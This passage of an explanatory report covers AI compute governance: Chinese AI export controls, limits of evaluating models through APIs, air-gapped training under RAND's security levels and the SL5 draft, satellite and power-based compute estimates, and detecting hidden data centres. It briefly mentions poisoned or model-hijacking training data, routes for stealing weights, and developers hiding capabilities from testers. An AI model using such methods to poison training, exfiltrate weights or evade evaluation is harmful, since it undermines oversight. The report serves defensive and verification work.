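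The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Foreigners could therefore keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded.

An interim rule took effect on the day of the announcement and applies until the ministries adopt a final catalogue. It requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

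On 22 October the CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and could release their models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 财联社, reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has yet to release. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was also available to download that week.

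Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. Even if the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, most foreign users will notice little. But the government would hear about each release of a restricted model and would have a licensing system in place. If it later wanted to keep the weights in China, it could stop granting licences automatically.

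### Security and sales

Beijing's main stated reason for the rules is that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to attack power networks, defence systems and government computers. 央视新闻 quotes the ministry as saying that it wants to keep AI under human control, that other major economies have similar controls and that the rules don't target any country. The Kimi K3 results make the hacking concern credible.

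But the exemption for open releases fits that reason badly. Criminals can download published weights as easily as universities can, so requiring a licence to put a model on a foreign bank's servers does little to stop them if the same model is free online. The ban on malicious-code technology might close this gap, though it is unclear whether it would apply to a general model that is good at hacking. A wish to keep valuable technology in China explains the rules on private transfers better. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who said one purpose of the controls was to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

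The exemption makes more sense commercially. Chinese companies would lose many foreign users if developers had to wait for permission to download a model, or feared that the next version would never come. An analyst quoted by 财联社 said that many overseas customers had been holding back because they were unsure of the legal risk, and that a working registration process should reassure them. Beijing also wants influence over how other countries use AI, and promises easier exports to members of its World AI Cooperation Organization.

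### What a foreign analyst would lose

If Chinese companies kept their new weights private but still sold online access, foreign analysts could still test the models, but with less confidence in the results. A company could see the questions sent to its servers, so evaluators would risk revealing private tests. It could also block suspicious accounts, filter the answers or change the model between tests. Analysts could no longer retrain the model to remove its refusals, and might not know its size. The American companies switched off their system-level safeguards for the testers in July, but a Chinese company would have little reason to do the same for the US government.

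Testing a model through an online service gives a lower bound on its ability. If the model breaks into a simulated network, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the skill, it may have refused, or the company may be serving customers a weaker version. Tests on downloaded weights also give a lower bound, because someone might find a better way to use the model. But an analyst who retrains the model and spends heavily on testing it can get close to measuring its actual ability.

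If online access closed as well, the analyst would have to rely on several weaker kinds of evidence:

- **Scores the company publishes.** These may be too high, as DeepSeek's choice of tests suggests, or too low if the company has something to hide. Without access they don't reliably set even a lower bound.
- **Results that others can check.** A new mathematical proof or a working attack on real software shows a minimum level of ability, provided the analyst can tell how much of the work people did.
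- **Use inside China.** Chinese customers would still have access, and foreigners could try to borrow it, much as people in China get around Anthropic's restrictions. This gives a lower bound for the models on sale, but no information about undisclosed ones.
- **Chips, buildings and electricity.** Satellite studies of Chinese data centres can help estimate how large a model a company could train. They don't show whether it has trained one or how well it works.

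The analyst would find it hardest to show that a Chinese model can't do something. If the analyst has the weights, and a long, well-funded effort to get the model to design an attack fails, that is decent evidence that the model can't. Once both kinds of access have closed, a foreign government that sees no sign of a dangerous ability won't know whether the model lacks it or the developer has hidden it.

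## What does isolating a training facility cut off?

When a developer stops selling access to its models, outsiders lose one of their main ways of learning about them. They can lose many more if the developer disconnects its training computers from every outside network. US government agencies have used finished models on isolated networks since at least 2024, but no company or state has publicly reported training a frontier model on such a network.

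### How an air gap works

Data can leave a computer only through a physical channel, such as a cable, a radio signal, a disk or a person who has read the screen. A firewall leaves the cable in place and relies on software to filter messages, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can get in from another continent. An air gap removes the cable, so the attacker has to get something or someone into the building.

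Isolating a training facility from the internet makes digital attacks harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control computers had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, including digital access to air-gapped networks and picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.

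Some weaker measures resemble isolating a training facility. A company can keep a spare copy of the weights on a disconnected machine, which doesn't protect the copies in use. It can train a model on a connected network and run the finished version on an isolated one. Or it can keep the facility connected and limit how much data may leave.

A cap on outgoing data works because the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes them impossible to memorise and hard to smuggle out unnoticed, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains. RAND suggests a hardware limit of, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year, at which rate a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole file. But models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the thief needs only a quarter of the data and could finish in five years.

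A cap or an air gap protects ideas much less well, because researchers still know them when they go home. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some training techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### A training run behind the gap

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, is the most detailed public design for an isolated facility. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design has an air-gapped research network, which contains a more tightly sealed "weight enclave" for every machine that handles the model weights directly, including those used for training.

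The developer still has to collect its training data from the outside world. It first puts the data in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where software looks for poisoned examples and for text written to hijack a model. People review what the software flags, and the rest goes inside. Text is easy to move, since twenty trillion tokens take up about 80 terabytes, which fits on a few of the largest hard disks. Screening the data is much harder, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. An air gap therefore gives little protection against sabotage hidden in data the developer brings in.

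Code goes through a similar process. At an ordinary AI company, an engineer can change a program, add a free library from the internet and run the result on the training cluster within minutes. In the enclave, the chips run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Elsewhere on the air-gapped network, researchers and their AI models can try out less thoroughly reviewed programs on confined machines.

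Large clusters also need a steady supply of replacement parts. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. In an isolated facility, staff would inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before installing them, because a tampered chip could contain a back door. A supplier's technician could enter only with an escort. The company couldn't simply return a failed storage drive to its maker, because the drive might hold part of the weights.

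Staff would enter these areas through pairs of interlocking doors and leave their phones outside. The rooms would have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows except where safety codes require them. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Employees in another city could work on the network from an office built to the same standard, over a line protected by two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Because that line would run through the outside world, the isolation would depend partly on encryption. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

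Isolation limits how much data can leave the facility. The company can use less of that capacity by removing the model's written reasoning or by combining thousands of results into a summary. RAND's version of a fully isolated network allows no more than 50 gigabytes out per month, including disks and paper, and several people must approve each removal. The cap alone would not stop a patient thief, who could round a one-terabyte model's weights from 16 bits to 4 and remove the resulting 250 gigabytes in five months. In this design, the protection comes as much from the people checking each disk as from the cap.

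### What the developer gives up

A developer that isolates its training can't use ordinary cloud services. RAND doubts that standard cloud services could meet even its fourth security level, although a more specialised service might. Isolation also makes quick repairs difficult, because staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even when the system is down.

Isolation may also make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Groups of chips have to keep exchanging the adjustments they calculate during training, but the draft standard confines each enclave to one facility and bans network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers might carry updates between sites on encrypted disks once a day, at least for reinforcement learning, but they call this speculative. If it doesn't work, the developer has to do the whole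 training run in one very large facility, which is easier to see from space than several smaller ones.

The biggest commercial loss is the ability to sell access to the model. The draft standard's monthly allowance of 50 gigabytes holds roughly 12 billion tokens of text, which is about 9,000 words each for a million customers. The standard therefore makes most sense for a company that gains more from using its best model for AI research than from selling access to it. An air gap suits the undisclosed models that companies already keep for their own work.

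There is no good public estimate of how much isolation would slow research. AI Frontiers warns that it could delay development and put off talented people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Even a small slowdown would matter to the companies. An air gap that made research 10% slower would set a company back about five weeks every year. Anthropic's chief executive called his company's recent pretraining delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

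### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale shows how strong an attacker has to be before a company needs this kind of isolation. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Role of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | None, but the weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices |
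| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | One of three suggested ways to let staff work with the weights safely |
| **SL4** | Most operations by leading state hackers | Weights kept in physically separate systems, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special sealed hardware that never releases the weights |

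At the fifth security level (SL5), RAND expects companies to train models on an isolated network and serve customers from sealed hardware. In 2024, RAND knew of no such hardware. It concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

The roughly 30 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's requirements for SL5 are a reasonable synthesis of these views, but nobody has tested them at a frontier developer.

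### How close developers are to the fifth level

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft focuses on buildings, chips and staff vetting because these take years to prepare. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes a national effort with the same aim.

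Official standards are at an earlier stage. In July, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop with separate talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI (NIST, 2026). A draft NIST guide to AI data centres mentions physical air-gapping only as something operators "sometimes" need, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

Companies seldom report a security level, though Google did for Gemini 2.5. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. The same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4. That "Level 3" is on Anthropic's own scale, so it doesn't mean the company had reached RAND's SL3. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,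 Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, which name RAND's SL4. But Anthropic says it can't unconditionally commit to those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a February 2026 plan to simulate an isolated research environment at very small scale and measure the lost productivity. By May the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that staff had built prototypes and run real workloads in them, but had not prioritised matching physical security. The company plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". It has announced no such plan for training a frontier model, and the October update gives no figure for the lost productivity.

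### What already runs on classified networks

Running a finished model in isolation is well established. Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had put a version of GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for American intelligence agencies. The model could read their files but did not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not appear in another's answers. In 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory installed a reasoning model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which moved to a classified network. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for classified work in June 2025, and OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

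Adapting a model on classified data is a further step, because the secrets become part of the weights. There is much less evidence that this is happening. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, in data centres approved for secret work. A defence official described the plan, but that doesn't show that the training has begun. Such training uses far less computing power than building a frontier model from scratch.

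As far as the public record shows, training a frontier model entirely in isolation has only been proposed. A government could isolate a large cluster. El Capitan, a supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for classified nuclear-weapons work, has more than 40,000 processors of a kind that can also train AI. But a frontier developer would also have to move its data, software and hundreds of researchers inside, and keep changing the system as it learned what worked. A secret project might already have trained a model this way, so the lack of public evidence counts for less than it would with a commercial product.

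The widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that American companies were failing to protect secrets that China would want to steal. He called for fully air-gapped data centres with security like that of a military base, and predicted that the government would take a leading role by 2027 or 2028. His argument depends on AI becoming decisive for military power soon, and on isolation setting American companies back less than theft would. Anthropic takes the threat seriously but still thought in May 2026 that isolation might come too late, which bears on the second assumption.

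*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fictional scenario based on their forecasts. In it, China gathers much of its computing power at a highly secure site beside a nuclear power station and steals an American company's best model. The scenario plausibly explains why each side might close its facilities, but it isn't evidence that either has.

### What outsiders can still see

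Isolation removes the evidence that reveals what a model can do, and leaves most of the evidence that a large computing site exists.

| Evidence | Connected site | Isolated site |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's answers** | Customers and outside testers can question it | Only people admitted to the network can |
| **Network traffic** | Spies can watch its volume and timing, or try to break in | Little or none, apart from encrypted links between secure sites |
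| **Radio and power-line signals** | Equipment nearby may pick up clues about the computation | Shielding and power conditioning hide most of them |
| **Staff** | They travel, work remotely and talk to colleagues elsewhere | They face stricter rules, but recruitment is hard to hide |
| **Chips** | Orders and deliveries leave records | The same |
| **Buildings, power and heat** | Satellites can see construction and cooling equipment | The same |

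Commercial sites probably leak more signals than classified ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against such leaks outside classified settings. The draft SL5 design would smooth out the small changes in electrical current that might show what the chips are doing. It could not hide the site's total power use, because a site that uses as much power as a city still needs power lines. Analysts would have to use the site's size and supplies to estimate what it could train.

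Isolation does, however, make verification easier for an inspector whom the owner has let in. A company with a connected data centre can copy weights to another site or split a training run between several buildings, so an inspector would have to watch many connections. At an isolated site, the inspector could concentrate on the staging area, the few permitted links, and the disks and parts that go in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre as a promising approach. Otherwise, inspectors would have to find every running copy.

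Monitoring what leaves a facility isn't enough to enforce a limit on training, because a developer could train a forbidden model and use it for research without moving the weights outside. Inspectors would need evidence from the computers themselves, but the rules that keep out spies would make this hard to get. They would have to bring foreign devices into a room where even phones are banned, and they would be relying on logs kept by the owner.

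Even a perfect inspection of one site would not reveal a second site that the owner hadn't declared. Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centres to be hard to detect, so they favour tracking AI chips from the factory and checking that the chips stay where their owners say they are.

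## What can satellites, power data and chip counts reveal?

Analysts can count an isolated data centre's cooling units from space and estimate how many chips it could hold, often to within a factor of two. But the images don't show the model itself, and analysts may never look at the right building. Governments watch each other using national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own tools for observing another without its consent, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The public doesn't know how well those tools work on AI, but civilians have already learned a lot from commercial photographs.

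### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public count of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how staff estimate the number of chips at a site from images. They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and sometimes know only which county it is in. They search free, low-resolution satellite images for cleared land and large buildings, then buy higher-resolution images of likely sites. In Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised Amazon's data centres because the buildings matched an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana.

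From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by three things nearby:

- **Cooling units**, which are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators**, usually a row of plain rectangular boxes along one side.
- **A substation**, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States it is usually a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, while in China it is often indoors.

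The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

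The next step is to divide the cooling capacity by a small overhead factor, since lights and power supplies also give off heat. The result is the IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can use. Multiplying the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, gives the power of the whole facility.

The analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. They can't see which chips are inside, so they usually assume the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed.

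Permits and company statements help check estimates of a site's power capacity. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and power. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI's cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, because the same cooling unit can run at different settings. In two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other comparisons they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, and Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. But it adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger. Misidentified equipment can also cause large errors, as when Epoch AI mistook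 air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outside fans, though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) study whose author had also worked on Epoch AI's project, compares satellite pictures of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's press releases. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI site where xAI had been offered permits for 15. FAS nevertheless concludes that satellite pictures are better for following construction at a known site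 than for finding an unknown one.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the hub with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026 the hub covered 96 sites and an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in sites under 100 MW that Epoch AI hasn't studied yet, so it isn't necessarily secret.

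### Huawei's site at Horinger

The same method works in China, where permits are harder to find. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia built by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense rows of cooling towers, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

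The photographs also showed which buildings were running. One showed water vapour over a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" beside the fans indicated that they were turning when the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's start to June 2025 and reports three running by August 2026, with cars parked outside one of them. The fourth should open in December. Allowing for empty racks, Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings can use about 170 MW.

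Cottier and Bye estimate that those buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is about three quarters as fast as an H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

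Horinger can use about 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2, but its chips do much less work per watt. An analyst who looked at power alone and assumed that Huawei had filled the site with the same chips as Colossus 2 would have overestimated its computing power by a factor of about two and a half. The photographs don't show the type of chip, so that information came from Huawei's documents and estimates of its chip sales. An error in the sales estimates would carry over into the result.

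### From power to training compute

Analysts can go one step further and estimate how large a model a site could train. They need two formulas:

*Chips = facility power ÷ (overhead × power per chip)*

*Training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time*

The overhead accounts for the power used by cooling and everything else besides the computers. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches during training. In an illustrative case, a 1 GW site has an overhead of 1.25, and its chips each use 2 kW and can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The developer trains at 35% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds.

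*Chips = 1,000,000 kW ÷ (1.25 × 2 kW) = 400,000*

*Training compute = 400,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP*

That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Most of these inputs fit current hardware. The overhead lies between the values Epoch AI uses. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025 and estimated that they could cool about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 1.8 kW per chip. Network equipment brings that close to 2 kW. Parshall (2026) assumes 40% utilisation in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Parshall also calculates that, at today's pace of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. Ninety days is well within that limit.

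The assumed speed is probably too low. It is roughly the speed of Nvidia's B200 chip with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast. A new American site of this size could therefore perform more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The inputs are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the power per chip and the length of the run could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the chips use only 1 kW each and the run lasts 180 days, the total is four times higher, about 1.1 × 10²⁸. If both errors go the other way, the total is 6.8 × 10²⁶, about one-sixteenth of that.

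That is the worst case. If the errors are unrelated, they will often partly cancel. Two independent factor-of-2 errors combine into a factor of about 2.7 (2^√2), giving a range of 1.0 × 10²⁷ to 7.3 × 10²⁷. But some errors are related. An analyst who mistakes Huawei chips for Nvidia ones gets both the power and the speed wrong.

### What a compute estimate leaves out

The calculation gives the most training a site could have done in 90 days if it did nothing else. Many sites run models for customers instead. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, and has no current plans to train there. A photograph of the finished building would not show which use the chips were put to, and Bloomberg learned the purpose from people familiar with the plan.

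Electricity use can help identify training, which produces a repeating pattern as thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who could distinguish training from serving users by this pattern at a facility's meter. The method requires frequent readings from the site or the nearby grid, which a rival state is unlikely to hand over. Isolation is a less precise clue. An isolated site can't serve millions of customers, so it is more likely to be used for training or research.

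The total also does not show how many models the developer trained. It might have used 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations to train one very large model, to train 27 models with 10²⁶ operations each, or to run thousands of small experiments. The developer's abilities would be very different in each case.

The quality of the developer's algorithms is even harder to judge. Parshall puts current algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year, which means that developers need about a third as much compute each year to get the same result. If a developer kept a year of such improvements to itself, it could achieve with 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations what would take about 8 × 10²⁷ with the methods everyone else knows. If it kept two years of improvements to itself, the factor would be 9.

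An analyst who doesn't know whether the developer has that extra year must widen the estimate. Measured by last year's methods, the top of the range would rise from 7.3 × 10²⁷ to about 2.2 × 10²⁸, while the bottom would stay at 1.0 × 10²⁷. The highest value would be more than twenty times the lowest, even with a perfect measurement of the site's power.

The factor of 3 is an average. Progress may come in jumps, and if AI is speeding up research, as METR found at Anthropic, the current rate could be higher. An agreement that restricted AI research could lower it, and Parshall uses a factor of only 1.5 a year for that case. Secrecy can also slow a developer down if it cuts researchers off from ideas elsewhere. A closed site could therefore be a year ahead of the published methods or a year behind them, and satellite images of its cooling towers would not show which.

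### Looking for undeclared sites

All of this assumes that analysts know where the site is, but a state may not have declared it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats ruling out hidden sites as a separate task from checking known ones.

Satellites can help detect a data centre if it is large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares detection methods for sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the sort of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

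Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and nobody had tried to hide the sites. A state could disguise a data centre as part of another industry or put it underground. Scher and Thiergart point out that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to tell a data centre from anything else.

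Analysts can also **count chips**. A few companies make almost all of the most advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate how many exist and subtract those whose owners they know. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a January 2026 count that Epoch AI built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later total of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

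Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are, and stockpiles make them harder to count. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei kept up its production in 2024 and 2025 by drawing on a stockpile of chip parts made by TSMC of Taiwan. A count of Chinese factories' output alone would have missed those chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses the possibility of extra chips inside a data centre that inspectors already know about, in which case satellites would have no new building to find.

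**Power data** can reveal much smaller sites, but only to someone with access to the grid. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, with its cooling, uses about as much electricity as 20 American homes and keeps running at night, when most businesses are closed. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, perhaps 20 to 40 kW at each site. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

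Parshall assumes that the meter readings have not been falsified. That is reasonable for an American regulator looking for a private company's hidden site, but a government hiding its own project could also control the utility. Parshall also does not consider power from outside the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a site larger than Horinger.

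Even China's total data-centre capacity is uncertain from abroad. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Its own estimate, based on tracking over 1,000 facilities, is more than 24 GW, which includes ordinary data centres as well as AI sites.

**Customs and financial records** can also provide evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data to track key components across borders, though this would miss anything a country makes for itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power without information about the customers who buy it. Large projects would be hard to hide in a budget because they cost $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI. A 10 MW site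 would cost under $400 million, which a government could easily hide.

**Thermal images** could reveal a building that is much hotter than its stated purpose would explain. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can pick out details 3.5 metres across. FAS expects useful signs of data centres to be visible at that resolution but leaves the testing to future research. Steelworks and chemical plants are also hot, so heat is little more than a reason to look more closely.

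**Intelligence and insiders** can reveal what photographs can't, such as a site's purpose. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews as main layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. States could use all three main layers with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

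### How much could stay hidden, and for how long?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their figure of a million untraced chips is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But a million H100-equivalents in one place would be nearly as large as Colossus 2, so the owner would have to hide one of the biggest data centres in the world.

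With 8-bit numbers and the utilisation from the earlier example, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, roughly what xAI used to train Grok 4. If the compute used in frontier training has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs now use about ten times as much. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than two years to match Grok 4's total.

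A hidden site that never grew would soon fall behind. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the amount of computing that fits under a fixed power limit is also growing, because chip performance per watt rises about 1.6 times a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, a 10 MW site could do almost five times as much useful work each year. It would still lose ground to the leaders, but these gains would bring it to any fixed level of danger sooner. Hidden sites are therefore a bigger problem for an agreement meant to keep anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability than for one meant to stop a rival from taking the lead.

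There are fewer estimates of how long a site could stay secret. Parshall asks how many random inspections would expose a secret American training run of 10²⁶ operations within two years. The run is spread over 131 small clusters, hidden among about 235,000 businesses large enough to mask them. The chance that *n* visits all miss is roughly (1 − 131/235,000)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% after 5,300 visits, or about 2,650 a year. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10²⁷ operations on 20,000 H100s in one place would use about 32 MW, and only around fifty American industrial sites are large enough to mask that much power. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right place always finds the chips.

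Such a calculation doesn't work for a government that controls who may visit. When its site is discovered may depend mostly on the people who know about it. As an invented example, suppose 300 people know about a site and each has a 1 in 500 chance per year of revealing it convincingly. There is then a 45% chance that someone reveals it in the first year and a 70% chance within two. This treats each person's chance as independent, but a government that frightens one employee into silence has probably frightened the others too.

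### Combining weak signals

Most signs of a hidden data centre have innocent explanations, but several together can make a strong case. To measure how strong using Bayes' rule, analysts start with the odds that a building is a hidden data centre, then multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each new sign. The ratio is how many times more often the sign would appear at hidden data centres than at other buildings.

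Take a factory with a 1% chance of being a hidden data centre, or odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratios here are made up for the example:

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability if this were the only sign |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the same amount of power day and night | 6 | 6% |
| It has more cooling than its stated purpose needs | 5 | 5% |
| Customs records show deliveries of fast network equipment | 4 | 4% |

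None of these alone would justify a diplomatic protest. Together they multiply the odds by 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. The new odds are 120 to 99, a probability of 55%, which is enough to justify closer satellite imaging or a request for an inspection.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that among innocent buildings, one sign doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful here, because a cold-storage warehouse runs day and night and also needs a lot of cooling. Once analysts know about the steady power use, the extra cooling might have a ratio of only 1.2 instead of 5. The three signs would then multiply the odds by 29, giving a probability of 23%. Intelligence reports can mislead in the same way if three informants all heard the story from the same person.

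A lack of evidence raises the same problem. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival has a large hidden site. If it exists, satellites would miss it 20% of the time, chip counts 50% and insiders 50%. If those failures are independent, all three would miss it only 5% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the probability to about 1%. But a government that can disguise a building from satellites may also be good at hiding purchases and keeping staff quiet. In the worst case, the other two methods fail whenever satellites do, and the probability falls only to about 5%.

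## Can inspectors check a closed facility without learning its secrets?

A government can use satellites and chip counts to find a suspicious building, but someone usually has to go inside to find out what the chips are doing. The owner will fear that anyone who can check a training run can also steal the model. Researchers have designed ways for foreign inspectors to check a data centre's work while the model's weights, data and code stay in the building. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works in a large data centre, and training a model is harder to check than using it to answer customers' questions.

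Researchers call the party that opens its facility the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have both roles.

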